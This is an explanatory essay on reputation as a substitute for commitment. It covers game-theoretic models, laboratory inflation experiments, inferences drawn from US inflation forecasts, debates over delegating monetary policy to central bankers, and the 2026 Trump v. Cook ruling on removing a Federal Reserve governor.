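One example is a car mechanic. Each motorist's car is equally likely to need a tune-up or a new engine, and only the mechanic can tell which. An honest mechanic wants the right repair as much as the motorist does, while a dishonest one always replaces the engine. Motorists can see which repairs the mechanic has done but never learn which repairs the cars needed.

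Suppose the right repair is worth 1, the wrong one costs 3, and motorists think there is a 40% chance that the mechanic is dishonest. If they could rely on an honest mechanic to do the right repair, they would hire him as long as they put the chance that he is dishonest at 50% or less. Suppose the mechanic is honest and a car comes in that needs a new engine. If he replaces the engine, motorists raise their estimate that he is dishonest to 57%, and nobody hires him again. If he does a pointless tune-up instead, he proves that he isn't the dishonest type, and motorists hire him every period afterward. At q = 0.9, he does the tune-up because that future business is worth 9, far more than the tune-up costs him.

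Motorists foresee that the mechanic would give every car a tune-up, which is worth −1 to them on average, so they stay away. This happens whenever their suspicion of him exceeds a third, because one new engine would raise it past a half. A mechanic under suspicion of between a fifth and a third then has the same problem, because one new engine would raise it past a third, and the same reasoning extends step by step to the slightest suspicion. Ely and Välimäki found that as the mechanic becomes more patient, his payoff falls towards what he would get with no customers.

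The damage occurs because the right action sometimes looks like what a dishonest mechanic would do, and because motorists who leave stop seeing new evidence. A central bank faces the first problem when an emergency justifies inflation, since it might refuse to inflate for fear of seeming opportunistic. It doesn't face the second, because people would still see the results of its policy.

### Short memories

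Pei (2023), in *Reputation Effects under Short Memories*, finds that reputation doesn't always require a long record. In his model, buyers see how often a seller worked hard in the last K periods but not in what order, much as eBay has shown counts of recent ratings. A patient seller who works hard throughout can secure nearly the commitment payoff even if K is 1. This requires that he give up less by working hard when buyers trust him. A seller who finds it worthwhile to rebuild trust when he has little will then also find it worthwhile to keep it when he has plenty. The inflation game is a borderline case, since cheating gains the policymaker 2 whether people trust him or not.

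Buyers do well in every equilibrium only if memories are short enough. Suppose buyers trust a seller whenever they think hard work is at least 80% likely, and he shirks once every ten periods. A buyer who remembers ten periods sees one lapse and puts the chance of hard work today at 90%, so she buys, and he has no reason to stop shirking. If buyers remembered only three periods and he shirked once every three, they would put the chance at 67% and refuse to buy. When memories are longer, more buyers can punish a given lapse, but each has less reason to because she also remembers more periods of hard work.

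Short records do more harm when buyers watch one another. In Pei's paper on observational learning, each buyer sees every earlier buyer's choice but only a few of the seller's actions. In some equilibria, the seller does no better than he would without a reputation, however patient he is. A very patient seller will work hard for even a small chance of winning over the next buyer. In equilibrium, buyers can therefore respond so weakly to good work that later buyers learn almost nothing from their choices, and trust takes too long to build.

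Pei offers this as one explanation for persistent mistrust in some developing countries' markets for malaria drugs, fruit and milk powder. Showing each buyer a few more past sales wouldn't necessarily help. Inspecting a small share of current products and certifying the good ones would help, as long as bad products can't be certified. Only warning buyers about bad products wouldn't be enough.

### If everyone is tempted

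Most of these results assume that someone might keep a promise whatever the temptation. Pei (2020) drops this assumption in *Trust and Betrayals*. In this model, every seller gains by cheating a trusting buyer, and sellers differ only in how much honest work costs them.

Suppose a seller earns 1 by shirking when buyers trust him, and they trust him only if he is at least as likely to work hard as to shirk. If buyers know that hard work costs him 0.6, he can average at most 0.4. If they think the cost might be as low as 0.2, he can average at most 0.62 by Pei's formula, which is still less than the 0.7 he could get by binding himself. Of the costs buyers consider possible, only the lowest affects how close he can get to 0.7. To average 0.62, he has to exploit his reputation at times and rebuild it at others.

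The weakness of this approach is that equilibria without any trust also exist. Without a committed type to imitate, a patient seller may benefit from his reputation but is not guaranteed to.

### Conditions for reputation to replace commitment

Reputation comes closer to real commitment the more of these conditions hold:

- The player values the future enough to sit through the early doubt, and no known end is near.
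- People see some chance that he would keep his promise whatever he could gain by breaking it. Otherwise they have to share a rule for punishing breaches.
- Each of them acts on the best forecast for today and doesn't try to influence his later conduct.
- They can see what he does even when they don't trust him.
- Accidents are small or rare enough that people can punish bad outcomes without often punishing honest players.
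- He doesn't have to act badly in order to look good.
- Evidence of his recent conduct reaches the people who are deciding whether to trust him.
- Either the relationship is still young, or types change often enough that people never become certain of his.

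## Evidence from laboratory games and inflation records

Theory doesn't determine which equilibrium of the repeated inflation game people will reach, so some economists have paid people to play the game, and others have looked for the effects of reputation in actual inflation forecasts.

### Two containers of water

Duffy and Heinemann (2021), in *Central bank reputation, cheap talk and transparency as substitutes for commitment*, had students play a repeated version of the Barro–Gordon game in groups of one central banker and four forecasters. The instructions described two containers of water, the first standing for unemployment and the second for inflation. They mentioned neither term, in case students had existing feelings about inflation or unemployment.

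In each round, the forecasters guessed how much water the second container would hold at the end, and they earned more for accurate guesses. The computer added their average guess to the first container, because higher expected inflation raises unemployment unless actual inflation rises as much. The central banker then moved up to 80 units from the first container to the second. A further random amount, averaging 20 units, also moved from the first to the second, so he didn't fully control inflation.

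The central banker earned the most if unemployment ended at 120 and inflation at 40. Unemployment would average 140 if inflation matched expectations, so he had the usual reason to inflate more than people expected. In a single-round game, the only equilibrium is average inflation of 80. In *Central Bank Reputation, Cheap Talk and Transparency as Substitutes for Commitment*, an earlier draft of the paper, Duffy and Heinemann (2018) suggest counting each unit as 0.2 percentage points of inflation, which puts the single-round equilibrium 8 points above the target.

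After each round the computer rolled a die and ended the game on a six, so the next round counted five sixths as much as the current one (q = 0.83).

Given their payoffs, this was enough in theory for reputation to work. Without random shocks, a central banker who delivers 40 when people expect 40 earns 5,200 points. If he cheats, he does best by raising inflation to about 53, which earns him 5,733, a gain of 533. If people then expect 80 in the next round, he earns only 3,600. That loss of 1,600, discounted to 1,333, is two and a half times what he gained by cheating. One round of distrust is therefore enough to hold inflation at the target, provided that forecasters can tell he cheated. If they see only the outcome, they may mistake bad luck for cheating, but Duffy and Heinemann calculate that a q of 0.8 is still high enough.

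They compared seven versions of the game:

- **Discretion:** The forecasters guess first and the central banker then chooses. They see the resulting inflation but not his choice.
- **Commitment:** The central banker chooses first, and the forecasters see his choice before they guess.
- **Cheap talk:** The central banker announces a choice before the forecasters guess, but he is free to do something else.
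- **Policy transparency:** The forecasters guess first, as under discretion, but learn his choice after each round.
- **Cheap talk with policy transparency:** The forecasters can check each announcement against what he did.
- **Economic transparency:** The forecasters learn about that round's random shock to unemployment before they guess.
- **Committees:** Three students jointly act as the central banker under discretion.

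In the first six versions, 480 students in Berlin and Pittsburgh played about six games each, or 34 rounds in all, with new groups and roles for every game. The committee version used 56 students in Irvine, who kept the same role throughout.

| Version | Average inflation | Percentage points above target | Welfare, first 15 rounds | Welfare, last 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 45.1 | 1.0 | 87% | 92% |
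| Discretion | 74.8 | 7.0 | 65% | 64% |
| Cheap talk | 69.4 | 5.9 | 91% | 73% |
| Policy transparency | 78.6 | 7.7 | 70% | 61% |
| Cheap talk with policy transparency (12 rounds) | 77.9 | 7.6 | 71% | 63% |
| Economic transparency | 74.8 | 7.0 | 68% | 65% |
| Committees | 66.8 | 5.4 | 78% | 84% |

Welfare here is the central banker's earnings as a percentage of what he would earn in the most efficient equilibrium. The one-round equilibrium would give him about 66%. Under discretion he did no better than that, and Duffy and Heinemann couldn't statistically distinguish average policy from the one-round prediction. They conclude that reputation is a poor substitute for commitment.

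### Why the threat of distrust didn't work

Policy transparency should have made a large difference. When forecasters can see the central banker's choices and never forgive a breach, a q of only 0.25 is enough for reputation to sustain the target. The actual q was more than three times that, but inflation was no lower than under discretion. So neither impatience nor poor monitoring explains the result.

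The forecasts suggest a simpler reason. When inflation rose by 10 units, forecasters raised their next guess by only about 2 units under discretion and about 1 under policy transparency. A central banker who cheated by 13 units therefore had little to fear, because he could expect the next guess to rise by about 3 units, whereas the punishment in the theory raises it by 40. The forecasters never arrived at the shared rule of distrust that Barro and Gordon assume, even though they all knew exactly what the central banker wanted.

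With cheap talk, the central banker earned 82% of the efficient payoff over all rounds, compared with 64% under discretion and 90% under commitment, but he gained mostly by misleading forecasters. They raised their guesses by about 0.4 units for each unit he announced, or 0.2 if they could check his choices afterwards. In the first 15 rounds, their guesses were about 13 units too low, equivalent to 2.7 percentage points of inflation, and the surprises reduced unemployment. In the last 15 rounds, central bankers inflated more and most of the gain disappeared. Forecasters still guessed about 9 units too low, so they learned more slowly than the standard theory assumes.

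Duffy and Heinemann also describe an experiment by Arifovic in which a computer played the central bank, announced its plans and learned from the results. Inflation stayed below the one-round equilibrium. But the experiment provides little evidence about whether reputation restrains people, because no person was deciding whether to break a promise as the central bank.

### Did flexibility help?

Reputation is supposed to be better than a fixed rule because the policymaker can still respond to shocks. In this game, a shock could raise or lower unemployment by up to 20 units, and an ideal central banker under discretion would offset two thirds of it. Under commitment he can't offset any of it, because forecasters see his choice and adjust their guesses to match.

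Theory therefore predicts steadier unemployment under discretion, with a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points against 1.6 under commitment. (Duffy and Heinemann count each unit of unemployment as 0.1 percentage points.) When students played the game, unemployment instead varied more under discretion, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points against 1.7 under commitment. Central bankers under discretion would have kept unemployment steadier if they had ignored the shocks and chosen the same amount every round.

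Duffy and Heinemann infer that there is no trade-off between credibility and flexibility, because commitment did better on both. They think discretion produced poor results because central bankers responded too weakly to shocks, forecasts varied from round to round, and a new student with a different strategy took over in every game.

This may not hold generally, because unemployment was steadier with committees than in any other version, including commitment, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A real central bank has more continuity than a student who holds office for six rounds, so the committees are probably the better guide to whether flexibility is useful. But their inflation was still 5.4 points above target, and only one of the eight came close to the efficient outcome. It isn't clear whether they did somewhat better because three people discussed each decision or because the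 same people made every decision in a session.

### An experiment where reputation worked

Arifovic and Sargent (2003) got a much more encouraging result from a similar game. In Duffy and Heinemann's account, one student acted as the central bank for three to five forecasters and could not commit to a policy. In about three quarters of the sessions, the students reached the efficient low-inflation outcome and stayed there for some time. Some of these groups later moved back towards the one-round equilibrium.

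Duffy and Heinemann think timing may explain the difference. Their central banker saw the forecasts before choosing inflation, so he could calculate the gain from a surprise. In Arifovic and Sargent's game, the central bank and the forecasters chose at the same time. The bank learned the forecasts only afterwards, so it couldn't see a forecast and then set inflation above it.

The timing shouldn't matter in equilibrium, since the central bank can work out what people expect. It may matter a lot to a student playing the central bank, who has to notice the temptation to inflate before giving in to it. Duffy and Heinemann argue that their timing is more realistic because central banks consult surveys and market forecasts before setting policy.

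The two experiments differed in other ways too. Duffy and Heinemann told everyone how the economy worked and let students play both roles, while Arifovic and Sargent did neither. A student who doesn't know how the economy works can't easily see that surprise inflation would benefit them, and may settle on low inflation because it has gone well so far. To isolate the effect of timing, an experiment would have to change only the timing.

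### The peasant and the dictator

Van Huyck, Battalio and Walters tested reputation in a game about taxes. A peasant decides how many beans to eat and how many to plant, and a dictator taxes the harvest. With commitment, the dictator sets the tax before the peasant plants. Under discretion, he sets it after planting, when he could take the whole harvest. As in Duffy and Heinemann's experiment, the same pair plays another round with probability 5/6.

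Duffy and Heinemann report that reputation was an imperfect substitute for commitment here too. The outcome under discretion was more efficient when planting earned a higher return.

A simplified version of the game shows why the return might matter. Suppose each bean the peasant plants grows into 1 + r beans, and he plants only if he expects to get at least one back. A dictator who keeps his promise can take r beans each round. If he seizes the whole harvest, he gets one more bean, whatever r is, but the peasant then stops planting. Since the game lasts another five rounds on average, the dictator loses 5r beans in future taxes. Keeping the promise is worthwhile when r is at least 20%, and the advantage grows with r.

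This dictator cares only about his own revenue, unlike a central banker who shares the public's aims. Coordination is also easier in this game, because one peasant who feels cheated can stop planting by himself, while four forecasters have to raise their guesses together.

### What students can and can't stand in for

The main advantage of these experiments is that researchers decide who can commit. Real governments often change their monetary institutions because inflation expectations are out of control, so the effect of the new institution is hard to separate from the effect of the crisis. In the laboratory, Duffy and Heinemann could change one rule and compare the results.

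The experimenters used students, and defend this by arguing that comparisons between versions of the game should apply to real central banks better than the exact numbers do. This seems fair for the broad finding that commitment beats discretion, but less convincing for the size of the gap. One game in six ended after its first round, and no central banker in the games had a previous record or a successor to protect. Real central bankers also know the theory of time inconsistency, and some economists think knowing about the problem is enough to overcome it.

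The experiment also tests only one theory of reputation. The forecasters knew the central banker's payoffs, so by design they had no uncertainty about his type. They might have suspected that some students were unusually honest, but the experimenters didn't create any committed types for others to imitate. The results are therefore evidence against relying on a shared rule of punishment, but much weaker evidence about the theory in which people learn whom they are dealing with.

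### Inferring reputation from forecasts

Professional forecasters in the United States kept predicting too little inflation in the 1970s and too much after about 1980. King and Lu (2021), in *The Rise, Fall and Stabilization of U.S. Inflation*, argue that these persistent errors arose because people were gradually learning what type of policymaker they had. Many economists have instead taken the errors as a sign that people had a mistaken model of the economy.

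In their model, both types announce the same plan for inflation, but an opportunist then chooses whatever inflation suits him in the current quarter. Actual inflation differs from what either type intends by a random error with a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points, so people can't identify the type from a single quarter's inflation.

King and Lu infer the policymaker's reputation, meaning how likely people thought it was that he was committed, from the Survey of Professional Forecasters because nobody recorded it directly. They use the median forecasts for one and three quarters ahead. A temporary shock, such as a rise in oil prices, mostly affects the nearer forecast, while reputation affects both because it lasts longer. For each quarter from late 1968 to 2005, they find the shock and the reputation that make the model exactly match both forecasts.

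They then calculate the inflation each type would have aimed for in that quarter and compare it with actual inflation, which they had not used to estimate reputation. If they have the right type, the gap should average about zero.

| Period | Average gap if the policymaker was an opportunist | Average gap if he was committed |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1981 | 0.13 points | 1.5 points |
| From 1981 | −1.0 points | 0.02 points |

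The earlier policymakers look opportunistic and the later ones committed. King and Lu date the change to the start of 1981, more than a year after Paul Volcker, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, announced new operating procedures. They acknowledge that this date may be controversial.

They estimate that reputation fell from about 0.7 in 1968 to 0.1 in early 1981 and then rose above 0.9 by 2005. They also calculate that if people had known throughout that the policymaker was committed, inflation would have risen to about 4% in the mid-1970s under the same shocks, and prices would have fallen for a time in 1975 and 1976.

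The model also explains why inflation took so long to rise. In King and Lu's calibration, an opportunist whom people trust to meet a 1.5% inflation target aims only half a percentage point above it. If they know he is an opportunist, inflation ends up about 8 points above the target. Each small overshoot reduces people's trust in him and raises expected inflation, which leads him to choose more inflation. People are slow to learn which type he is while his reputation is good, because the two types then behave so similarly.

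### How Volcker regained trust

King and Lu (2025), in *Evolving Reputation for Commitment*, extended the data to 2024 and estimated the probability of a change in policymaker along with reputation, instead of fixing the dates of changes as before. The pattern was much the same. Reputation fell almost to zero by the end of 1980 and was above 0.8 after 2000.

King and Lu checked their model by comparing the inflation it implies with actual inflation. The model's average squared error was 1.32, compared with 1.58 for professional forecasters' one-quarter forecasts. This comparison favors the model, because its estimates for each quarter use later surveys that the forecasters couldn't have seen. King and Lu report that estimates made without those later surveys also follow inflation closely.

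They then asked how much of the fall in inflation in the early 1980s came from the policymaker deliberately building a reputation. In their main model, a committed policymaker whom people doubt chooses inflation so low that an opportunist wouldn't choose it, so people learn faster that he is committed. During 1981 and 1982, he aims for inflation two to three percentage points below what an opportunist would choose. His reputation rises from under 0.1 to over 0.4 by the end of the recession, and inflation falls from about 10% to 4%.

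King and Lu also simulated a committed policymaker who ignores his effect on what people learn. He chooses almost the same inflation as an opportunist, so his reputation stays near 0.2 for years and inflation falls much more slowly than it actually did. In this account, the harsh policy was worthwhile partly because it was hard to imitate, much like the temporary fall in prices that proves toughness in Vickers's model.

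The estimates depend on several choices that the data can't confirm. King and Lu give both types nearly the same aims, so in their model any lasting change in policy must come from commitment. A chairman who disliked inflation more than his predecessors might have produced similar data. King and Lu also mention a rival account by Primiceri, in which policymakers rather than the public were learning. They chose the opportunist's incentives partly so that the model could produce inflation as high as in the 1970s, so matching that height isn't independent evidence.

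The bigger limitation here is that King and Lu's opportunist cares only about the current quarter, so he can't fear losing his reputation. Trust restrains him only by lowering expected inflation, which gives him less reason to inflate. The model therefore excludes by assumption the case in which reputation replaces commitment. If King and Lu are right, a good reputation was very valuable to the United States, but inflation stayed low after 1981 because US policymakers really were committed.

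### Raising interest rates to be believed

*Monetary policy without an anchor*, a European Central Bank working paper by Bocola, Dovis and colleagues, studies a central bank that can't commit but cares about the future. The bank may be a "Hawk", which puts more weight on stable inflation, or a "Dove", which puts more weight on output. People infer its type from the interest rates it sets. When a shock pushes prices up, the bank raises rates further than it otherwise would, and accepts a deeper fall in output, so that people will think it more hawkish and expect less inflation.

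How far it should go depends on how much people's expectations respond. Bocola and colleagues measured this around central bank meetings in six economies, mostly from 2010 to 2024. They treated the change in short-term market interest rates over a two-day window as the policy surprise, and compared it with the change in the inflation markets expected five to ten years ahead. Looking that far ahead helps exclude the ordinary effects of higher rates, which should fade sooner.

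| Economy | Change in long-run inflation expectations after a one-point surprise rise in rates (market measure) | Same, survey measure |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | −0.48 | −0.18 |
| Chile | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Mexico | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Euro area | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| United Kingdom | −0.05 | 0.16 |
| United States | −0.09 | −0.04 |

Only the Brazilian estimates are statistically distinguishable from zero. Markets there seem to have learned something lasting about the central bank from its decisions. The bank began raising rates in March 2021, more than a year before the United States or the euro area did. In the minutes of its meeting, it mentioned the risk that inflation expectations would move away from the target.

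Bocola and colleagues fitted their model to Brazilian data to see how much a central bank's concern for its reputation would change policy. To build its reputation, the bank in the model fought inflation as if each point of lost output lowered inflation by four times its direct effect. The figure rose to nine times when people were especially unsure of the bank's type. As its reputation improved, the bank could control inflation with smaller changes in interest rates.

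The size of the Brazilian effect is uncertain. The market estimate has a standard error of 0.18, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to −0.8. Market prices also include compensation for inflation risk, which a surprise may change even if expected inflation stays the same. Surveys avoid that problem but are less frequent, so other news between surveys can affect the answers. The survey estimate for Brazil is much smaller and only just distinguishable from zero.

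The results near zero are also hard to interpret. In the model, expectations don't respond to surprises if people are already sure that the bank is a Hawk or already sure that it is a Dove. Bocola and colleagues reasonably take the other five economies to have firmly anchored expectations, but one also needs to know the level of those expectations to tell the two cases apart.

Even for Brazil, the estimates give more direct evidence that people learn from interest rate decisions than of why the central bank makes them. The claim that the bank raised rates partly to build a reputation rests on the minutes and the model. The comparison between countries also cannot separate the effects of a good reputation from those of the institutions that may have helped produce it, because the countries differ in their laws and inflation history as well as in how much people trust the central bank.

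## Whether delegation and reputation can each work alone

A government whose promises nobody believes can hand monetary policy to someone credible. In the best-known proposal of this kind, Rogoff (1985) suggested in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* that governments appoint a "conservative" central banker, meaning one who dislikes inflation more than the public does. Rotondi (2000) notes in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation* that economists regard this as the first example of strategic delegation in monetary policy.

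### The conservative central banker

In the running example, where a = 1 and b = 2, an agent who puts a larger weight, a′, on the harm from inflation delivers inflation of b/a′ instead of b/a. With a′ = 4, inflation is 0.5% instead of 2%, and people expect it. She makes no promise and needs no reputation, because she already wants 0.5%.

Reputation can hold inflation at (b/a)(1 − q)/(1 + q) in Barro and Gordon's model. To match this, the agent's weight must be

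a′ = a(1 + q)/(1 − q)

She has to care three times as much about inflation as the public does at q = 0.5, and 19 times as much at q = 0.9. Such a person would be hard to find, and appointing her would be even harder to defend.

She would also respond too weakly to emergencies. In the earlier case, where b is 1 in four years out of five and 6 in the fifth, the ideal rule lets inflation be five percentage points higher in an emergency than in a calm year. An agent with three times the public's weight would raise it by 1.7 points, and one with 19 times the weight by only 0.3.

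| Who sets inflation | Calm year | Emergency | Average inflation | Public's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with the public's weight | 1% | 6% | 2% | 0 |
| Agent with twice the weight | 0.5% | 3% | 1% | −1 |
| Agent with three times the weight | 0.33% | 2% | 0.67% | −0.89 |
| Agent with 19 times the weight | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.11% | −0.20 |
| Government restrained by reputation, q = 0.5 | −0.33% | 4.67% | 0.67% | −1.78 |
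| Government restrained by reputation, q = 0.9 | −0.89% | 4.11% | 0.11% | −1.99 |

The best agent here puts twice the public's weight on inflation. A tougher one lowers average inflation further, but the public loses more from her weak response to emergencies than it gains. Rogoff likewise concluded that the banker should be more averse to inflation than the public but shouldn't ignore everything else. Reputation does much better in this table because it lowers average inflation without making policy less responsive to emergencies.

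Later economists found a way to avoid this drawback. Rotondi credits Walsh, Persson and Tabellini, and Svensson with incentive schemes and targets that remove the inflation bias entirely. For example, the government could appoint someone with the same weights as the public and penalize her by 2 for every point of inflation. She would then set inflation at π = b − 2, which is −1% in calm years and 4% in emergencies. This is the ideal contingent rule, with an average loss of −2, so in theory the contract is slightly better than reputation.

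### The objection that delegation only moves the problem

The case for delegation assumes that the government leaves the agent alone. McCallum objected in 1995 that delegation only relocates the time-inconsistency problem, since a government tempted to break a promise is equally tempted to overrule or replace the agent who keeps it. Perino (2008), in *How Delegation Improves Commitment*, adds that a government with some means of making its delegation credible could presumably use the same means to make the policy itself credible.

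If people expect 0.5% inflation from an agent who puts four times the public's weight on inflation, the government could override her after they set their wages and deliver 2%. Its loss would fall from 0.125 to −1, a gain of 1.125. Delegation therefore holds only if the government faces a penalty of at least 1.125 for overriding her. A tougher agent requires a larger penalty, because lower expected inflation increases the government's gain from a surprise.

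| Agent's weight relative to the public's | Inflation she delivers | Government's gain from overriding her | Lowest q at which a year of distrust deters it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.67% | 0.89 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5% | 1.125 | 0.6 |
| 19 | 0.11% | 1.80 | 0.9 |

In the last column, the only penalty for an override is that people expect 2% inflation for the next year. The discount factors in that column are exactly those at which the government could have kept the same promise itself. With or without the agent, a government can get 0.5% inflation if q = 0.6 but not if q = 0.5. If the penalty for an override is only a loss of trust, McCallum is right and the agent adds nothing. She is useful only if overriding her carries a penalty that breaking an ordinary promise does not.

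Some economists think Rogoff's proposal avoids the objection. Rotondi quotes Alesina's argument that dismissing a conservative central banker is institutionally harder than going back on an announcement. But Rotondi points out that this argument simply assumes delegation is hard to undo, and that if this difficulty protects Rogoff's banker, it should also protect Walsh's contract.

### What an override costs

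The time it takes to change the institution also matters, since the government has to act before people can revise their wages. Persson and Tabellini replied to McCallum that delegation requires an institution that is hard to change "within the time horizon of existing nominal contracts". If wage agreements last one year, a government that needs two years to change the central bank's law cannot surprise people by doing so. It may still change the law, but people will then expect 2%.

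Moser (1999) and Keefer and Stasavage (2003), both cited by Perino, found that delegation improves commitment when the government contains several players with different aims who can each veto a change. For example, a president might want to override the central bank when the legislature does not. But two chambers that both want a boom before an election will both agree to override the bank, so their veto power doesn't help.

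Persson and Tabellini also mention a loss of reputation. By the arithmetic above, that loss can't justify delegation by itself, but it can make up part of the required cost. At q = 0.5, a year of distrust costs the government 0.94 of the 1.125 needed to protect an agent delivering 0.5%. Legal and political costs of 0.19 would cover the rest, provided people expect 2% after an override.

The protection doesn't have to be absolute, and some weakness in it can be useful. Lohmann (1992) studied a central banker whom the government can override at a fixed cost. Suppose the banker puts three times the public's weight on inflation and an override costs 2. In a calm year the government would gain only 0.22 by overriding her, so it doesn't. In an emergency she would prefer inflation of 2%, but the government would then gain 8 by overriding her and setting it at 6%. If she foresees this, she delivers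 4%, which makes an override no longer worth its cost, so the government never has to use one. The public's average loss falls from −0.89 to −1.29, even though average inflation rises from 0.67% to 1.07%.

### Jensen's argument that protection can weaken trust

Jensen (1997) argued that a higher cost of overriding the bank can make low inflation less credible, although one would expect it to help. In his model, as Rotondi describes it, the government announces a penalty scheme for the central banker, people set wages, and the government can then change the scheme. Changing it carries what Jensen calls a reappointment cost, which grows with the square of the change.

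If people play this game once, a higher cost lowers inflation, but never quite to zero unless the government cares only about the cost. But when the game repeats and people punish a breach with one year of distrust, delegation makes zero inflation harder to sustain than if the government set policy itself.

A simpler version, with a fixed cost of overriding the central bank, shows how this can happen. Suppose q = 0.9. A government with no central bank can easily sustain 0.5% inflation, because it would gain 1.125 by cheating but lose 1.69, after discounting, from a year in which people expect 2%. Now suppose it has a central bank, and overriding it carries a cost of 0.5. If the government overrides the bank this year, it can still appoint an agent next year who delivers 1%, and people will believe she will do so because overriding her would gain the government exactly 0.5. A breach therefore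 raises expected inflation to 1% rather than 2%, and the government loses only 0.34 after discounting. Adding the override cost brings its total loss to 0.84, which is less than the 1.125 it gains, so it cheats.

In Jensen's model, a government that needs a discount factor of 0.67 to sustain zero inflation without delegating might need 0.74 if it delegates and reappointment costs are modest, according to the formula Rotondi reproduces. The required discount factor approaches 1 as those costs rise. Jensen concluded that economists had put too much emphasis on delegation.

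The argument depends on the bank's protection surviving the breach. If people decide after an override that the law protects nobody, they will expect 2% the next year whatever kind of agent the government appoints. The two costs then add up to 2.19 in the fixed-cost example, almost twice what is needed. Jensen's assumption suits a government that adjusts a central banker's contract from year to year, but seems less suited to a public sacking, after which people would have good reason to doubt that the next banker is any safer. Rotondi adds that Jensen's model has the usual weaknesses of trigger strategies.

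### The central banker's own reputation

Rotondi's main reply is that Jensen gave only the government a reputation to protect. In Rotondi's version, the government announces a penalty scheme for the central banker, who then announces an inflation target. People then set wages, the government decides whether to change the scheme, and the central banker chooses inflation.

Suppose the central banker values her reputation enough to meet the target even if the government softens her penalty. Softening it would then produce no surprise inflation to offset the reappointment cost, so the government leaves the penalty unchanged. This works only if the government chooses a penalty under which she would meet the target whether or not it later changed the terms.

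Rotondi proves that such a penalty exists once the government puts enough weight on reappointment costs. The required weight is below 0.5, on a scale where squared inflation has a weight of 1, so the costs can be moderate. In this model, the government delegates only if it is too impatient to keep inflation at zero through its own reputation. Delegation therefore supplements reputation when the government's own is too weak, by giving someone else a reputation to protect.

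Driffill and Rotondi similarly find, in *Delegation of Monetary Policy*, that delegation with reappointment costs lets more economies sustain zero inflation, and that the additional economies have relatively high discount rates. It makes sense that impatient governments benefit most, since their promises are the ones that fail without help.

These results offer weaker protection against a government that wants a different banker. In Rotondi's model, "reappointment" means changing the penalty, and the same person stays in office with her reputation intact. If the government can replace her with an ally, it also removes the reputation she has built. The model also assumes that people will expect her to meet an announced target. Rotondi cites Driffill's suggestion that an inflation target can coordinate people on one equilibrium. This is plausible, but Rogoff found the same answer unconvincing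 when governments announced the target.

Delegation may also help by making breaches easier to see, because a change in the bank's legal terms is public, whereas cheating on inflation can be mistaken for a forecasting error. Rotondi cites models by Alnowaihi and Levine (1996) and Herrendorf (1998) in which delegation improves credibility when people can observe its terms but can't monitor policy perfectly. Jensen objected that these models assume the transparency that produces the result. Obstfeld and Rogoff similarly warned that a government could secretly compensate a central banker for accepting more inflation. Secret payments seem less of a danger where bankers must vote in committees and publish their reasons, but quiet political pressure would have the same effect.

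### When the best policy isn't known in advance

Perino accepts McCallum's premise that a government has no better way of committing to an institution than to a policy. In this model, the government still does better by delegating if it doesn't know in advance which policy will be best.

In the example, a firm works on a public project and gets paid if the project succeeds. Once the work is done, the government would rather not pay. It can write the payment into law at a cost c, and would have to pay c again to repeal the law. The promise is credible only if paying the firm costs no more than repealing the law. A more expensive legal procedure, such as a constitutional amendment, therefore makes a larger payment credible.

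If the government knows what the project is worth, delegating the payment decision to an official changes nothing, because the government would override the official in exactly the cases where it would have broken its own promise. Perino concludes that McCallum is right about this case.

Suppose instead that the project may turn out to be nearly worthless, and that no law can specify in advance how to tell. If the law sets a payment of 10, the firm works equally hard on worthless and valuable projects because it gets 10 either way. An official with discretion can pay 10 for a valuable project and little or nothing for a worthless one. The firm anticipates this and saves its effort for valuable projects. Because a high credible payment now goes mostly to good projects, the government is willing to give up more to commit itself, and its credibility rises.

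This partly reverses the argument for reputation from flexibility, because the government doesn't have to keep the decision for itself to stay flexible.

The model assumes that the official resists the temptation to refuse payment after the firm has done the work. An advocate of delegation would have to explain why officials would resist, perhaps because of their training, their career incentives or their wish to be reappointed. Perino shows why a government would want such an official, and says that when the best policy is fixed, advocates still have to justify the claim that delegation improves commitment.

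### Independence and inflation across countries

Alesina and Summers (1993) compared industrial countries and found that those with more independent central banks had lower average inflation, without visibly worse growth or unemployment. Supporters of delegation would expect this, at least if a good contract or some flexibility keeps the central bank from responding too weakly to shocks. Perino cites a 2001 survey by Berger, de Haan and Eijffinger for similar correlations between delegation and credibility.

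Posen objected in 1995 that central bank independence isn't enough by itself. According to Rotondi, Posen found no support for the claim that independence makes disinflation more credible, and argued that a country also needs a coalition committed to protecting the bank, most importantly the financial community. Rotondi notes that Posen offered no formal model and that Alesina disputed his results.

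If Posen is right, central bank independence and low inflation may be correlated across countries because they share a cause. Powerful groups that dislike inflation may demand both, and their country might have had low inflation even without legal protection for the central bank. A country without such groups could adopt the same law, but its government might ignore it.

Comparing average inflation in countries with independent and dependent central banks can't settle this, because hostility to inflation isn't distributed at random. But Posen's coalition can also fit within the delegation theory. In the running example, if overriding the central bank would anger bondholders or voters, the government has a reason not to do it, and that makes the bank's 0.5% credible. The coalition then keeps inflation low by protecting the bank's independence. Even so, legal independence explains less than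 the correlation suggests, and reforms should work best where some organized group will defend them.

### The attempt to remove a Federal Reserve governor

A dispute in the United States shows more closely what protects a central bank, because the president challenged the protection while the statute stayed the same. The law gives the seven governors on the Federal Reserve's board staggered 14-year terms and lets the president remove them only "for cause". No president had tried to remove one until August 2025, when President Trump announced that he was firing Lisa Cook over allegations that she had made false statements on mortgage documents in 2021, before she joined the board. She denied the allegations and sued, and a federal district court ordered that she stay in office while the case continued.

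In *Trump v. Cook*, the Supreme Court left that order in place on 29 June 2026. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for a 5–4 majority, held that courts can review whether a president had cause, and that "cause" sets a substantial threshold. Whether alleged misconduct meets that threshold depends partly on how serious it is and how closely it relates to a governor's duties. The president also had to tell Cook what the evidence was and give her a chance to respond, which he had not done.

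The opinion contains a version of the time-inconsistency argument. Roberts recalls that Alexander Hamilton wanted private directors to run the first national bank so that it could resist "the temptations of momentary exigencies". He also writes that governments often favour short-term gains over long-term growth. For Roberts, the key question is whether an alleged cause really makes someone unfit or is only a way to get a "more congenial" replacement. That question is close to asking whether a removal is an override.

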